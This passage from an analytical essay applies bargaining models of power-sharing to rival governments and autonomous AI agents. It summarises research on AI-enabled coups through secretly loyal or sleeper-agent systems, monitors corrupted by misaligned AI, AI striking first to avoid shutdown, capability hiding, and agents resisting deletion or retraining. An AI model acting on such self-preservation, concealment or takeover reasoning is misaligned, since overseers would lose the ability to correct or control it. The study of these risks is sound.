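Wucherpfennig applies a statistical version of this model to ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2017. The data contain 29,734 observations, each covering one group in one year, and the group shared executive power in 10,644 of them. There were 221 outbreaks of conflict, about one for every 135 observations. Governments chose strategically which groups to include. They mostly left out weak groups and brought in stronger ones, but where institutions were weak they also tended to exclude groups much stronger than themselves. Power-sharing still reduces conflict after the model accounts for these choices, and an analysis that ignores them understates the effect by almost 20%.

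Selection seems, on balance, to make power-sharing look slightly worse than it is. This encouraging result depends on the model. Wucherpfennig measures a group's strength by its share of the population, which is a rough guide to who would win a war, and treats each government as facing one challenger at a time. The data also count bloodless coups as peaceful power-sharing, so an arrangement would appear as a success even if one partner took all the power without killing anyone.

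*What do we know about power sharing after 50 years*, a review of articles published between 1969 and 2018, also finds that power-sharing has generally positive effects across regions and types of institution. A review can't remove the biases of the studies it collects, but it is hard to argue from this literature that sharing power usually makes war more likely. It is more useful to ask why some arrangements last.

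### Why a share can make a rival more dangerous

Dictatorships are useful cases to study because a dictator who breaks a promise often has no court or electorate to fear. In his work on authoritarian rule, the political scientist Milan Svolik starts from the premise that rulers in these regimes have trouble making binding promises and that violence is always available as a last resort. Allies can stop a dictator from taking more than the agreed share only if they can threaten to rebel. Councils and parties help by letting allies see what the dictator is doing before it is too late to act.

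Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, add that a deal shares power only if it both divides the spoils and shifts power, so that the ruler would lose something by breaking it. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but they have no means of defending those benefits. By this standard, a government that let a rival use half of a data centre but could cut off access at any time would not be sharing power.

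Institutions can deter a government from breaking a settlement, for example if the rival controls part of the legislative agenda or a court can rule against the government. This works badly where it is most needed. A ruler can ignore weak institutions, so a promise to respect them gives the rival little assurance. If institutions are very strong, a small concession may grow into a large one, so the ruler may refuse to make it.

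The other source is force, as when a ruler lets rebels keep their weapons or gives a rival the defence ministry. The rival can then use its soldiers to defend its share of power, but it can also use them to take the rest. In Chad in 1979, a settlement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among three warring parties. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government and had won by 1982. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, uses this case to show how a concession meant to prevent a war can help a rival win one. Paine also notes that ethnic groups in Africa with posts in central government launch coups more often, and succeed more often, than groups without them.

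Paine's model shows why a ruler might then refuse to share power at all, even if refusing means war. The opposition can threaten a revolt only from time to time. Bribes may not satisfy it, because the ruler can stop paying once the threat has passed, so it wants a permanent share of power. But that share would make the opposition stronger.

Here is a much simpler version with invented numbers. Control of the government is worth 100, and each side loses 10 if there is a revolt. The opposition has a 40% chance of winning, so it can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from a revolt, and the ruler can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. A deal that gave the opposition 35 and the ruler 65 would be better for both. But suppose the deal can be enforced only by giving the opposition the defence ministry, which raises its chance of winning to 70%. The opposition can then expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a revolt, and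 it will demand at least that much. The ruler would keep at most 40, which is less than the 50 expected from fighting now.

The opposition might sincerely promise to be content with 35, but the ruler has no reason to believe it will keep that promise once it holds the ministry. Both sides now have a commitment problem. In this example, the ruler will share only if doing so leaves the opposition's chance of winning at 60% or less. A concession that protects a rival without helping it attack would avoid this problem, but concessions that do the first often do the second too.

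Meng and colleagues reduce this to three conditions. The challenger must be able to punish a ruler who refuses to share. The challenger must prefer living with the deal to using its new power against the ruler. The ruler must prefer the deal to the alternative, despite losing power and income.

Syria before its civil war illustrates the third condition. Wucherpfennig argues that the ruling Alawite minority, about 13% of the population, had reason to fear that the Sunni majority, about 65%, would remove and persecute the Alawites if allowed into government. On this view, arming the opposition made a deal harder because it gave the rulers more to fear. More leverage for the weaker side can help start power-sharing, but too much seems to prevent it.

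### A checklist of supports

We infer from the cases and studies six supports to look for in any precedent, though no single source lists them all. The supports can partly replace one another, so an arrangement with four is not necessarily safer than one with two. For example, rivals with little to gain from a fight can manage without a strong guarantor, as Andorra's princes did. For each support, we should ask whether it actually existed, what a party could have gained by leaving the settlement if that support had been missing, and whether the settlement outlived it.

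1. **Turnover of rulers.** Did leaders leave office regularly, for reasons they couldn't control? A French president who somehow seized all of Andorra would soon have to pass it on to a successor.
2. **Dependence on other people.** Whom did each ruler need, and could those people refuse to cooperate? Swiss governments needed voters to accept their laws, which gave parties outside the council a way in.
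3. **Modest stakes.** How much would the winner have gained, including any advantage in later disputes? Britain and France had little to win in the New Hebrides. Schleswig and Holstein were small too, but the quarrel over them was tied to the leadership of Germany.
4. **No gain from striking first.** Could a party do much better by attacking or quitting now than by waiting to see whether the other side kept its word? Andorra's ban on castles reduced this temptation. Asking rebels to disarm before an election that they expect to lose increases it.
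5. **An outside guarantor.** Was there one, and was it both willing and strong enough to act? The German Confederation was willing to act against Prussia but too weak to stop it.
6. **Institutions that make promises credible.** Would the rules still have protected a party after it became weaker? In Burundi, the Tutsi minority received more seats than its numbers warranted, and major laws needed a two-thirds majority, so losing an election did not mean losing all influence.

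## Whether rulers can be replaced and whom they depend on

In the three-round dispute over the data-centre complex, B attacked because A was about to become much stronger. An immediate war was worth 140 to B, while peace was worth only 110 (100 from round one and 10 from the other two combined). This assumes that A stays strong.

Suppose instead that A's advantage depends on its current leader, who has a 50% chance of leaving office after round one. If the leader leaves, the odds return to even, and B can expect 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 90 from the remaining rounds. If the leader stays, B can expect 10. On average, B can therefore expect 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50 from those rounds. Peace can now bring B 100 + 50 = 150, which is more than 140, so the deal holds. It would hold for any chance of departure above 37.5%.

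This only works if the advantage is personal to the leader. It might come from generals who trust only that leader, or from an expensive programme that any successor would cancel. A second data centre is different, because a new leader would inherit it after an election.

Turnover can preserve peace when A's strength depends on its leader, but it can also destroy a deal when A's good faith depends on its leader. Suppose the second site is permanent, but A's leader is unusually honourable and would give B 50 from round two even though A could get away with giving 10. B expects 150 from peace and accepts. If that leader instead has a 50% chance of losing office to someone who would offer only 10, B expects 100 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 130 from peace, and attacks.

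B's own elections can also affect whether it accepts a deal. Suppose B's leader cares only about rounds spent in office and has a 50% chance of being in office in each of the last two. Those rounds are then worth 50 each to the leader instead of 100, which makes all three rounds worth 200. War is worth 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 90, while a deal that gives B all of round one is worth at least 100, so the leader accepts the deal. A leader who cared about what B gets in every round, in office or not, would reject it.

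A single succession can reverse a state's foreign policy, as it did in Russia in 1762. Empress Elizabeth's armies had helped bring Prussia close to defeat when she died that January. Her successor, Peter III, admired the Prussian king, and within months he made peace and returned the land Russia had occupied. Prussia no longer faced a Russian threat, and Austria lost an ally.

More systematic evidence is thin. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by the research organisation Forethought on whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, cites two relevant sources. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, still unpublished when the report came out, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer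 if people didn't age. This suggests that most dictators lose power in other ways, often because people around them force them out. Both could be right, since successors may change a great deal even if old age removes few rulers. Neither source shows how often successors break a predecessor's agreements with a rival, which B would most like to know.

### Preserving a ruler's aims

In the government case, elections and deaths continue, but a ruler might be able to use AI to stop them from changing anything. Forethought argues that this will become technically feasible once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The argument has three steps:

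1. A ruler stores their aims in an AI system that has spent a long time learning how they would decide difficult cases. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its authors would have thought about new technology, but this system could answer their questions. Error correction and copies in many places protect it from damage.
2. AI systems that share those aims take over all the work the institution needs to survive. If their values might have shifted as they learned, the institution can start up a fresh copy in its original state and let it decide, or take a majority vote among systems with different experiences.
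3. If the institution already dominates everyone else economically and militarily, it can watch potential rivals closely enough to stop any of them from catching up.

Forethought is fairly confident that a dominant institution's aims could be preserved and that the institution could be defended. It is less sure that AI systems would carry out those aims faithfully for so long, because nobody can rule out every source of drift. It does not claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

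While A and B share power, neither has the dominance that the third step requires, but a ruler who controlled only A could still use the first two steps to make the succession in A meaningless. A permanent ruler in A would harm the deal if B was keeping the peace in the hope of a weaker successor, as it did when A's strength depended on the ruler personally. If B trusts the current ruler's word, permanence would help the deal, because B would no longer have to fear a less honourable successor.

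All of this depends on alignment. If A's ruler tried to preserve their aims in an AI system that turned out to have different ones, the system itself would become the permanent ruler, and the bargain would fall under the case of autonomous AI agents.

### Retiring an AI agent

AI agents don't grow old, but people routinely replace AI systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the owner of an AI system can legally modify or destroy it at will, and has a strong incentive to do so. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is much less valuable than a replacement with 80% overlap. In governments that use AI, the AI systems can therefore turn over much faster than politicians do, and people decide when this happens.

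In the agent case, people have lost the power to replace their rulers. An agent might retire in favour of a more capable successor, but it would presumably choose one that shared its goals, since any other choice would defeat them. This is closer to a king naming an heir than to an election. One agent might also conquer another by forcibly deleting or retraining it. Even if no one replaced an agent, what it learned could alter its values, and its partners might not notice the change.

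Competition could also replace some agents with others. Mohseni models a population of different versions of AI systems, in which those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned versions leave people 10% of what they hold and misaligned versions leave them nothing. The misaligned versions can reinvest more, so they spread unless punishment takes at least 10% of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate half the resources of those caught, the misaligned versions lose 25% on average and die out.

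But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread among them. With these numbers, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than 60% of the population and take over if they make up more. Voters can remove a ruler who keeps too much for himself, but in this model keeping more helps a variant spread, so turnover protects people only while someone outside the competition punishes the worst offenders.

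An agent also has more to lose from giving up power than a politician does. A president who loses an election keeps a home, a pension and a party that may win next time, but an agent that another system deletes can do nothing more for its goals, so it has much more reason to resist. If agents rotated control of the data-centre complex, they would probably need to let the outgoing agent keep running on its own hardware.

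### Obedient AI and the people a ruler needs

If most dictators fall because other people stop supporting them, turnover depends partly on rulers needing those people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to govern and workers to produce. An order to shoot protesters fails if enough soldiers refuse. AI that did these jobs better than people would let a ruler manage without human help. The AI need not be misaligned, so rulers can stop depending on people even when governments control the AI.

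The most direct route is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a state hurriedly buys robot soldiers because tensions with a rival are rising. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots therefore carry out some illegal orders, including orders that could help with a coup, even if nobody was planning one when the state bought them.

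An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced employees with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the chief executive, and that generation would do the same to its successors until some of them controlled weapons. No human employee would have to know. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it. This shows that concealment is possible, but not that it would survive the military's checks.

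A few people could instead keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons or hack into the army's existing robots. They might not need to control all of the army's forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. Working day and night, they would do the mental work of 5 to 50 billion people. For physical work, Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production, but robots would need to improve a great deal before they could do everything people do.

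After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force because AI could do the strikers' work. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped with the coup, which creates another commitment problem. A general might demand a promise of shared power in return for help, but the ruler will have no reason to keep it once robots can do the general's job. A general who foresees this should refuse to help while the ruler still needs generals. That offers some protection, but only if enough generals recognize the danger in time.

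Forethought also considers what happens if the plotters' AI only pretends to be aligned. The coup might succeed at first, but the AI systems would then seize power themselves, and B would be sharing the complex with AI agents.

Forethought recommends several safeguards. Developers should:

- write rules that forbid their AI to help with a coup, and have independent groups test whether it follows them
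- inspect models, training data and training code for secret loyalties
- adopt security that works even against their own senior executives
- tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and give several independent parties access to the same capabilities

Governments should write these measures into contracts and law, and build enough technical expertise in the executive and the legislature to oversee AI companies. They should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought also advises against merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

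Forethought accepts that a leader who wants to seize power could remove the safeguards first, but argues that a leader could not remove some of them single-handedly and that others would be hard to drop once they were working well. Some leaders might consider a coup only if they saw a clear chance of success.

The better safeguards seem to work by making rulers depend on other people again. If A's robot soldiers come from three suppliers, and each supplier's systems refuse illegal orders, a president who wants to use them in a coup must win over or deceive all three suppliers. That is some protection, but three chief executives are much easier to pressure than 100,000 soldiers. Rivalry with B adds to the risk because it gives A a reason to deploy its systems before anyone has finished checking them.

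### What people could get from AI that needs them less

With autonomous AI agents, people would have to bargain with the AI itself. Mohseni asks whether people could stay as well off as they were before AI if the AI didn't care about them at all. A peaceful bargain can still leave people worse off, so Mohseni compares it with the world before AI. Earlier work mostly compared peace between humans and AI with war.

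The model starts with a fixed stock of resources, of which people get a share x. Their welfare is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s measures how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything (x = 1) and s is also 1. Only the product of s and x affects welfare, so people are as well off as before when sx = 1, which means they need a share of 1/s. In Mohseni's own example AI triples productivity and people need a third of the resources. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need 10%.

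Whether people can get 10% depends on how much the AI needs them. Suppose the AI could produce 1,000 units of whatever it values if it had all the resources and full human cooperation. If it could produce only 600 without people, it would gain from giving them 10%, because it would still have 900. If it could produce 950 without them, it would refuse. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most the fraction of its output that depends on them, which is 40% in the first example and 5% in the second. Multiplying all these outputs by ten would change neither percentage, so the limit depends on the AI's independence rather than its capability.

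People may also have leverage because they can do damage. Suppose the AI can produce all 1,000 units without them. If people could destroy 200 units, the AI would give up to 20% of the resources to avoid a fight. If they could destroy only 50, it would give up no more than 5%, which would leave people with about 62% of their earlier welfare. People must be able to destroy more than 10% of the AI's output to secure the 10% of resources they need.

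That threat weakens as the AI's output grows. If the AI produced 10,000 and people could still destroy only 200, the most they could extract would fall from 20% of its output to 2%. The AI would also be better off without people, so this bargain would be deterrence rather than partnership.

All these percentages are upper limits. If the AI is a much stronger bargainer, it might offer people only the share that keeps them working. If that share is 5%, people could end up with 5% even if the AI could produce nothing without them, as long as having no deal would be worse for them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62.3% of them, some deal could have left both the AI and people better off than they would be without each other, but they reached one in only 36.8%. These figures describe the combinations Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

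Once people have no leverage over the AI, they need it to care about them. In Mohseni's model, the AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and human welfare. If the AI is fully independent and people need 10% of the resources, the weight on human welfare must be at least 14% when a full set of resources is worth 1 to the AI, and at least 94% when it is worth 100. These percentages depend on how we measure the two payoffs, so they matter less than the general result that an AI with more use for each resource has to care more about people before it will give any up.

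The weight approaches 100% only if the AI's goals are insatiable. When Mohseni assumes that resources don't become more valuable to the AI as it gets more capable, none of the combinations requires a weight of 90% or more. Mohseni also assumes that more capable AI will need people less, but acknowledges that if new tasks for people keep appearing, AI might never stop depending on people.

People may also have leverage for a while because they may be able to stop the development of more independent AI. They would do so if they expected the next bargain to be worse than the present one, even when both sides could gain from going ahead. This is Fearon's commitment problem with people as the declining side. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, people wastefully stop development in 65% of the possible futures when the AI doesn't care about them. This rises to 86% when the AI puts a weight of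 80% on human welfare, and falls to zero once the weight reaches 99.8%. Moderate alignment makes the problem worse here because it gives people a better deal now, so they have more to lose if development continues.

To use this leverage well, people would have to know how capable the AI is. But if they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned one might hide its abilities. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to stop an AI based on its capability alone.

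### Which people keep leverage

Humanity has been a single party in the model so far, but an AI may need some people much more than others. If it can get the same help from any of several similar groups, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal, however badly the AI needs the help. Power-station workers who bargained separately would therefore have little leverage, even if every data centre relied on them. They might have a lot if they organised and nobody else could do their jobs.

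Mohseni illustrates the difference with an elite that makes up 5% of the population and controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as chips. Without any alignment, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent. For the same result, everyone else needs the AI to put a weight of 81% on their welfare when it is half independent, and 96% when it is 90% independent. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that everyone else bargains from a weaker position and would suffer more if bargaining failed. If they had the elite's position, they would need no alignment when the AI is half independent.

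The same model can describe a government whose AI obeys it perfectly, with the ruler in the AI's place. Alignment then means how much the ruler cares about everyone else. Mohseni compares this with states such as oil producers, which depend little on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to them. A treaty between A and B could therefore last because each government needs the other's chips, even if neither needs its own population.

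### Why people might still do well

One reply to Mohseni is that people won't need much leverage, because AI will make the economy so large that they can live well on a tiny part of it. Mohseni agrees that satisfying people would take a smaller share of a larger economy, but points out that growth doesn't give an indifferent AI any reason to do it. People still need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

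An AI that doesn't need people could also leave them alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything they have. But it could harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy, much as a new industry can drive up rents in a small town. Competition among AIs for human workers would raise wages, but never above what the work was worth to the AIs.

The usual economic reply is comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein describe a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She saves money by hiring an accountant who takes a full hour and charges $300, because she can earn $500 in that half-hour. An AI whose goal was to discover prime numbers might similarly hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because maintenance would take time away from finding primes.

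Salib and Goldstein admit that the comparison has a weakness, because the lawyer has only so many hours, while an AI can copy itself and do both jobs at once. The AI may instead be limited by chips or energy, and if energy is the limit, people who use it are competitors as well as workers. Noah Smith, an economics writer who otherwise expects well-paid jobs to survive, says that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI. Mohseni adds that human work must be worth more to the AI than the share people need to live as well as before, not just worth something.

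### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein think that the law could keep the peace for as long as trade with people remains worthwhile. Their argument covers AI systems of moderate power, which are strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but not strong enough to be sure of winning a war. They begin with what happens if AI has no legal rights. The owners can shut a misaligned system down whenever they like, so it has a reason to strike first, and people have a reason to strike before it does. Here an attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The invented payoffs are:

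| | AI attacks | AI doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People don't attack** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects people to shut it down. A simple right not to be shut down doesn't help much either. The AI would have little reason to believe that people will keep respecting that right as it becomes more capable, and the right gives people nothing in return.

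Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI the right to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed. People could then give an AI computing time in return for a vaccine, and either side could sue if the other cheated. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because the winner could destroy the court. But courts can enforce small deals, and both sides can repeat them.

In the simplest version of the model, each side gains 3 from each trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack. Rights also give AI something to lose, so fines and other penalties could start to deter it.

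Peace in this model depends on how much the parties value future gains. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth even 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is better. Peace can be worth more than a surprise attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. That might be easy with thousands of trades a day, but it would be much harder with a few large trades a year.

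Trust also matters, because even with a long future of trade ahead, a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Rights alone therefore wouldn't rule out mutual attack, but they can make peace better than betrayal for a side that believes the other will keep trading.

Trade also has to continue with no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack just before it, then before the one preceding it, and so on back to the start. An AI that could predict when it would stop needing people might reason the same way. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if human labour loses its value. Mohseni argues that the gains from trade shrink to nothing as the AI becomes independent, which is when people would need the protection most.

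Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. All these traders were people who continued to need one another, so the evidence is more relevant to two governments than to an AI that might one day not need anyone else.

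Two AI agents could also trade. If one is better at designing chips and the other at running power stations, each has a reason to keep the other going. But this dependence might not last, because an agent could train copies of itself to do the other's job.

Salib and Goldstein mention that people might preserve some leverage with a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AI if AI took over. In Mohseni's terms, the system in the example above would have to threaten more than 10% of a fully independent AI's output, and keep doing so as that output grew. The AI would also have to be unable to disable the system.

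Laws that still bound an independent AI would protect people who had no leverage left, but someone would have to enforce them, as with Hanson's proposal for a law that all parties accept. Mohseni adds that if another AI enforced them, people would depend on whether that AI cared about them, and that a constraint inside the independent AI would be a form of alignment. An agent that hires human technicians to keep the data-centre complex running has a reason to pay them and to accept a court's ruling when they complain. Once robots do the maintenance, the agent will obey the court only if it cares about the technicians or if someone can still force it to.

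## What is at stake, who could strike first and who could enforce the deal

Andorra's joint lords could leave each other alone partly because neither had much to gain by taking the other's half. But control of the strongest AI could be worth more than everything else the rivals own. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond. It might also find a way to stop nuclear retaliation, and then it could dominate its rivals completely.

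Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive less dramatically, through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would still have to make things, so Mazarr expects no single moment to give anyone total control. If Mazarr is right, the stakes at any one time are closer to those of past disputes.

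This disagreement is about the technology, so the answer should be much the same whether governments or agents are in control. But how much a party would risk to win everything depends more on who that party is.

### Half for certain or a gamble on everything

Suppose A can permanently keep half of the world's computing power, or attack B with a 60% chance of getting all of it and a 40% chance of being left with nothing. We ignore losses from the fighting itself for now.

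If every chip is worth the same to A, half of the chips are worth 50 and a 60% chance of winning them all is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, so A attacks. But most people would gain much more from their first share of the world's resources than from their last. In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, 1 − e^(−sx), with resources three times as productive as before AI (s = 3), half of everything gives a welfare of 0.78 and all of it gives 0.95. The gamble is then worth 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, which is less than 0.78, so A keeps its half. It would attack only if its chance of winning were above 82%.

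A party that always gains from more wants a share that matches its odds of winning, which doesn't necessarily make it reckless. If A and B both value every chip equally, the only split that neither would fight to change is 60–40. If both have the diminishing returns in the example, A would accept any share above 28% and B any share above 16%, which leaves a lot of room for a deal. Equal shares and equal turns in office need some of this room because they will rarely match the odds exactly. The destruction caused by war also creates room. If fighting destroyed a fifth of the chips, the gamble would be worth 48 chips to A even if A valued every chip equally, so A would settle for half.

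AI agents could easily be the party that is harder to satisfy. Mohseni notes that almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, but has to assume that each extra unit also becomes more valuable to an AI as the AI grows more capable. Developers might be able to prevent this. In a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving AI agents goals that they can largely satisfy, or making them care much less about the distant future. Ruling alone would then be worth little more to an agent than sharing power. But we are concerned with agents whose goals their developers failed to control, so we can't count on these measures.

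Governments aren't reliably cautious either. A state's 45% share of the chips may be worth very little if a rival with 55% can conquer it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best systems. A leader who expected defeat to mean death or prison might also take a risk that the population would refuse to take.

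### Sabotage as a deterrent between states

If a lead in AI could be decisive, a state that is falling behind has a reason to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose turning this danger into a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, so each would avoid starting one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a stand-off may develop by default. It describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

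According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the threat of sabotage is plausible because the most advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily. Most AI companies also have poor security, and their best chips come from fragile supply chains. The name echoes nuclear mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence depends on being able to survive an attack and retaliate, whereas sabotage would come before the rival had attacked anyone.

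Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state gains nothing by giving in, because it loses its programme whether it halts or is sabotaged. If success is worth 100 and sabotage has a 10% chance of failing, carrying on is worth 10, while halting is worth nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can reserve the worst sabotage for the most dangerous methods, above all "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with full autonomy. A state that avoided recursion could then keep a slower programme. If that programme were worth 30, the state would do better to comply.

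This reply depends on outsiders being able to tell the two kinds of programme apart. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal's designers admit. For example, when Anthropic rated its own research, it used internal records to distinguish work that its AI led from work that was fully autonomous. A foreign government would have to make the same distinction without those records.

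There might also be little time to react. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say months to years, and that threats can work without a precise threshold. As an example, they note that nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States hasn't said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. But unlike a grid failure, which everybody would notice, a secret training run might be over before anyone knew to object.

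Mazarr objects that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that poor intelligence would keep both sides ready to strike at short notice, and that a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could block an attack meant to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself, and that their proposal at least adds warnings, inspections and regular talks. They may be right about the source of the danger, but a public doctrine of sabotage could still make a nervous government act sooner.

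Mazarr would rather make a first strike pointless. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, spread out and protect their own, and keep the ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, and draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that rivals could see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

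Part of this argument would not apply to a jointly owned data-centre complex. If A and B both depend on the complex, neither can wreck it without hurting itself, and each can threaten to wreck it if the other cheats. This works only while neither side has a substitute, because once A finishes its second site, it can destroy the shared one and keep operating.

### Striking first when the rival is an agent

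Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would gain by attacking people who might shut it down. The AI earns a reward r in each period. People shut it down with probability p per period, and it values each period at γ times the one before. If it cooperates, it can expect

r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it attacks, it pays a cost C once and is then safe for good, which is worth

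γr / (1 − γ) − C

If the AI has a 1% chance of being shut down in each period (p) and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, cooperating is worth about 50r to it, where r is its reward per period. Attacking is worth 99r − C, where C is what it loses by attacking. The AI therefore attacks unless it would lose more than about 49 periods of reward by doing so. People who can work this out have a reason to shut it down first. Saklakov concludes that there can be no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing by attacking.

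The result depends heavily on the assumption that attacks always succeed. If half of them failed and failure meant destruction, attacking would be worth at most 49.5r, and the AI would cooperate even if attacking had no other downside. Saklakov has no theorem for several AIs, but the same reasoning suggests that two agents able to delete each other would both be tempted to attack quickly, unless each thought its attack might well fail.

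Copying could make a first strike much more likely to fail. A strike on one data centre would not eliminate an agent with copies in fifty others, and the survivors could retaliate. This is the kind of security that Mazarr wants for states. The threat of sabotage would restrain the agent's growth less, but its rival would also gain less from a surprise attack. This protection has limits. A copy hidden on a small server may survive but have too little computing power to matter. Identical copies are also likely to share the same security flaws, so one cyberattack could disable them all.

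Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that Saklakov's choice between obeying and attacking leaves out a third option. An AI could cooperate while it needed Earth's factories and gradually build its own industry elsewhere, for example on Mars. An early war would cut off the parts it needed, which raises C, and independence from people would later reduce p. Potapov doesn't quantify this and accepts that the two sides may not trust each other to keep cooperating.

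Room to expand in space might also help two agents share, since neither would need the other's hardware. But if both always wanted more, they might compete to expand fastest, and the one that got ahead could later take the other's share.

Faster decisions could make any of these confrontations harder to control. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall in US shares that cost about $1 trillion. SIPRI also describes a hypothetical case in which two states use AI agents for cyber operations. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it into more networks, and the defending agent learns that hitting back works better than waiting. The agents could escalate the conflict without either government deciding to.

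Speed can also help bargaining, since two AI agents could exchange thousands of offers while a foreign ministry drafted one. But the reply to an offer has to arrive before an attack succeeds. Autonomous agents would speed up both replies and attacks, so the net effect on bargaining between them is hard to predict. A government that requires human approval might need six hours to answer an offer when a cyberattack takes ten minutes. It could let its AI respond alone, but people would then lose control of the decision at the most dangerous moment.

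### Whether several powers would survive

Two parties can share power only if neither eliminates the other first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between two AI agents that start at different times. The leader eliminates the follower if

attack time < lag + defence time

Attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack once it is capable of one. Defence time is how long the follower needs to protect itself, and the lag is how far behind it started. In one example, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the follower would be ready after 101 and the leader would win by one unit. If both agents had fewer resources, the attack might take 150 and the defence 75. The lag would still be 51, so the follower would be ready after 126 and would survive.

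The follower is at a disadvantage because it has to catch up as well as build a defence. If it is months behind and attacks take days, the leader almost always wins. One set of guesses gives at least a 92% chance that only one agent survives, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer it to show how the model works, not as a forecast. The follower would do better if it were less far behind, or if human engineers found and fixed its security flaws before it had to defend itself.

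In fuller versions of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects to benefit. Having more agents makes an attack less attractive, because the leader has to defeat all of them and a failed attack could lead several to cut off trade. Differences between the agents also discourage an attack, because one method is less likely to work on them all. An agent that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a strong reason to defend itself, because being caught undefended is the worst outcome.

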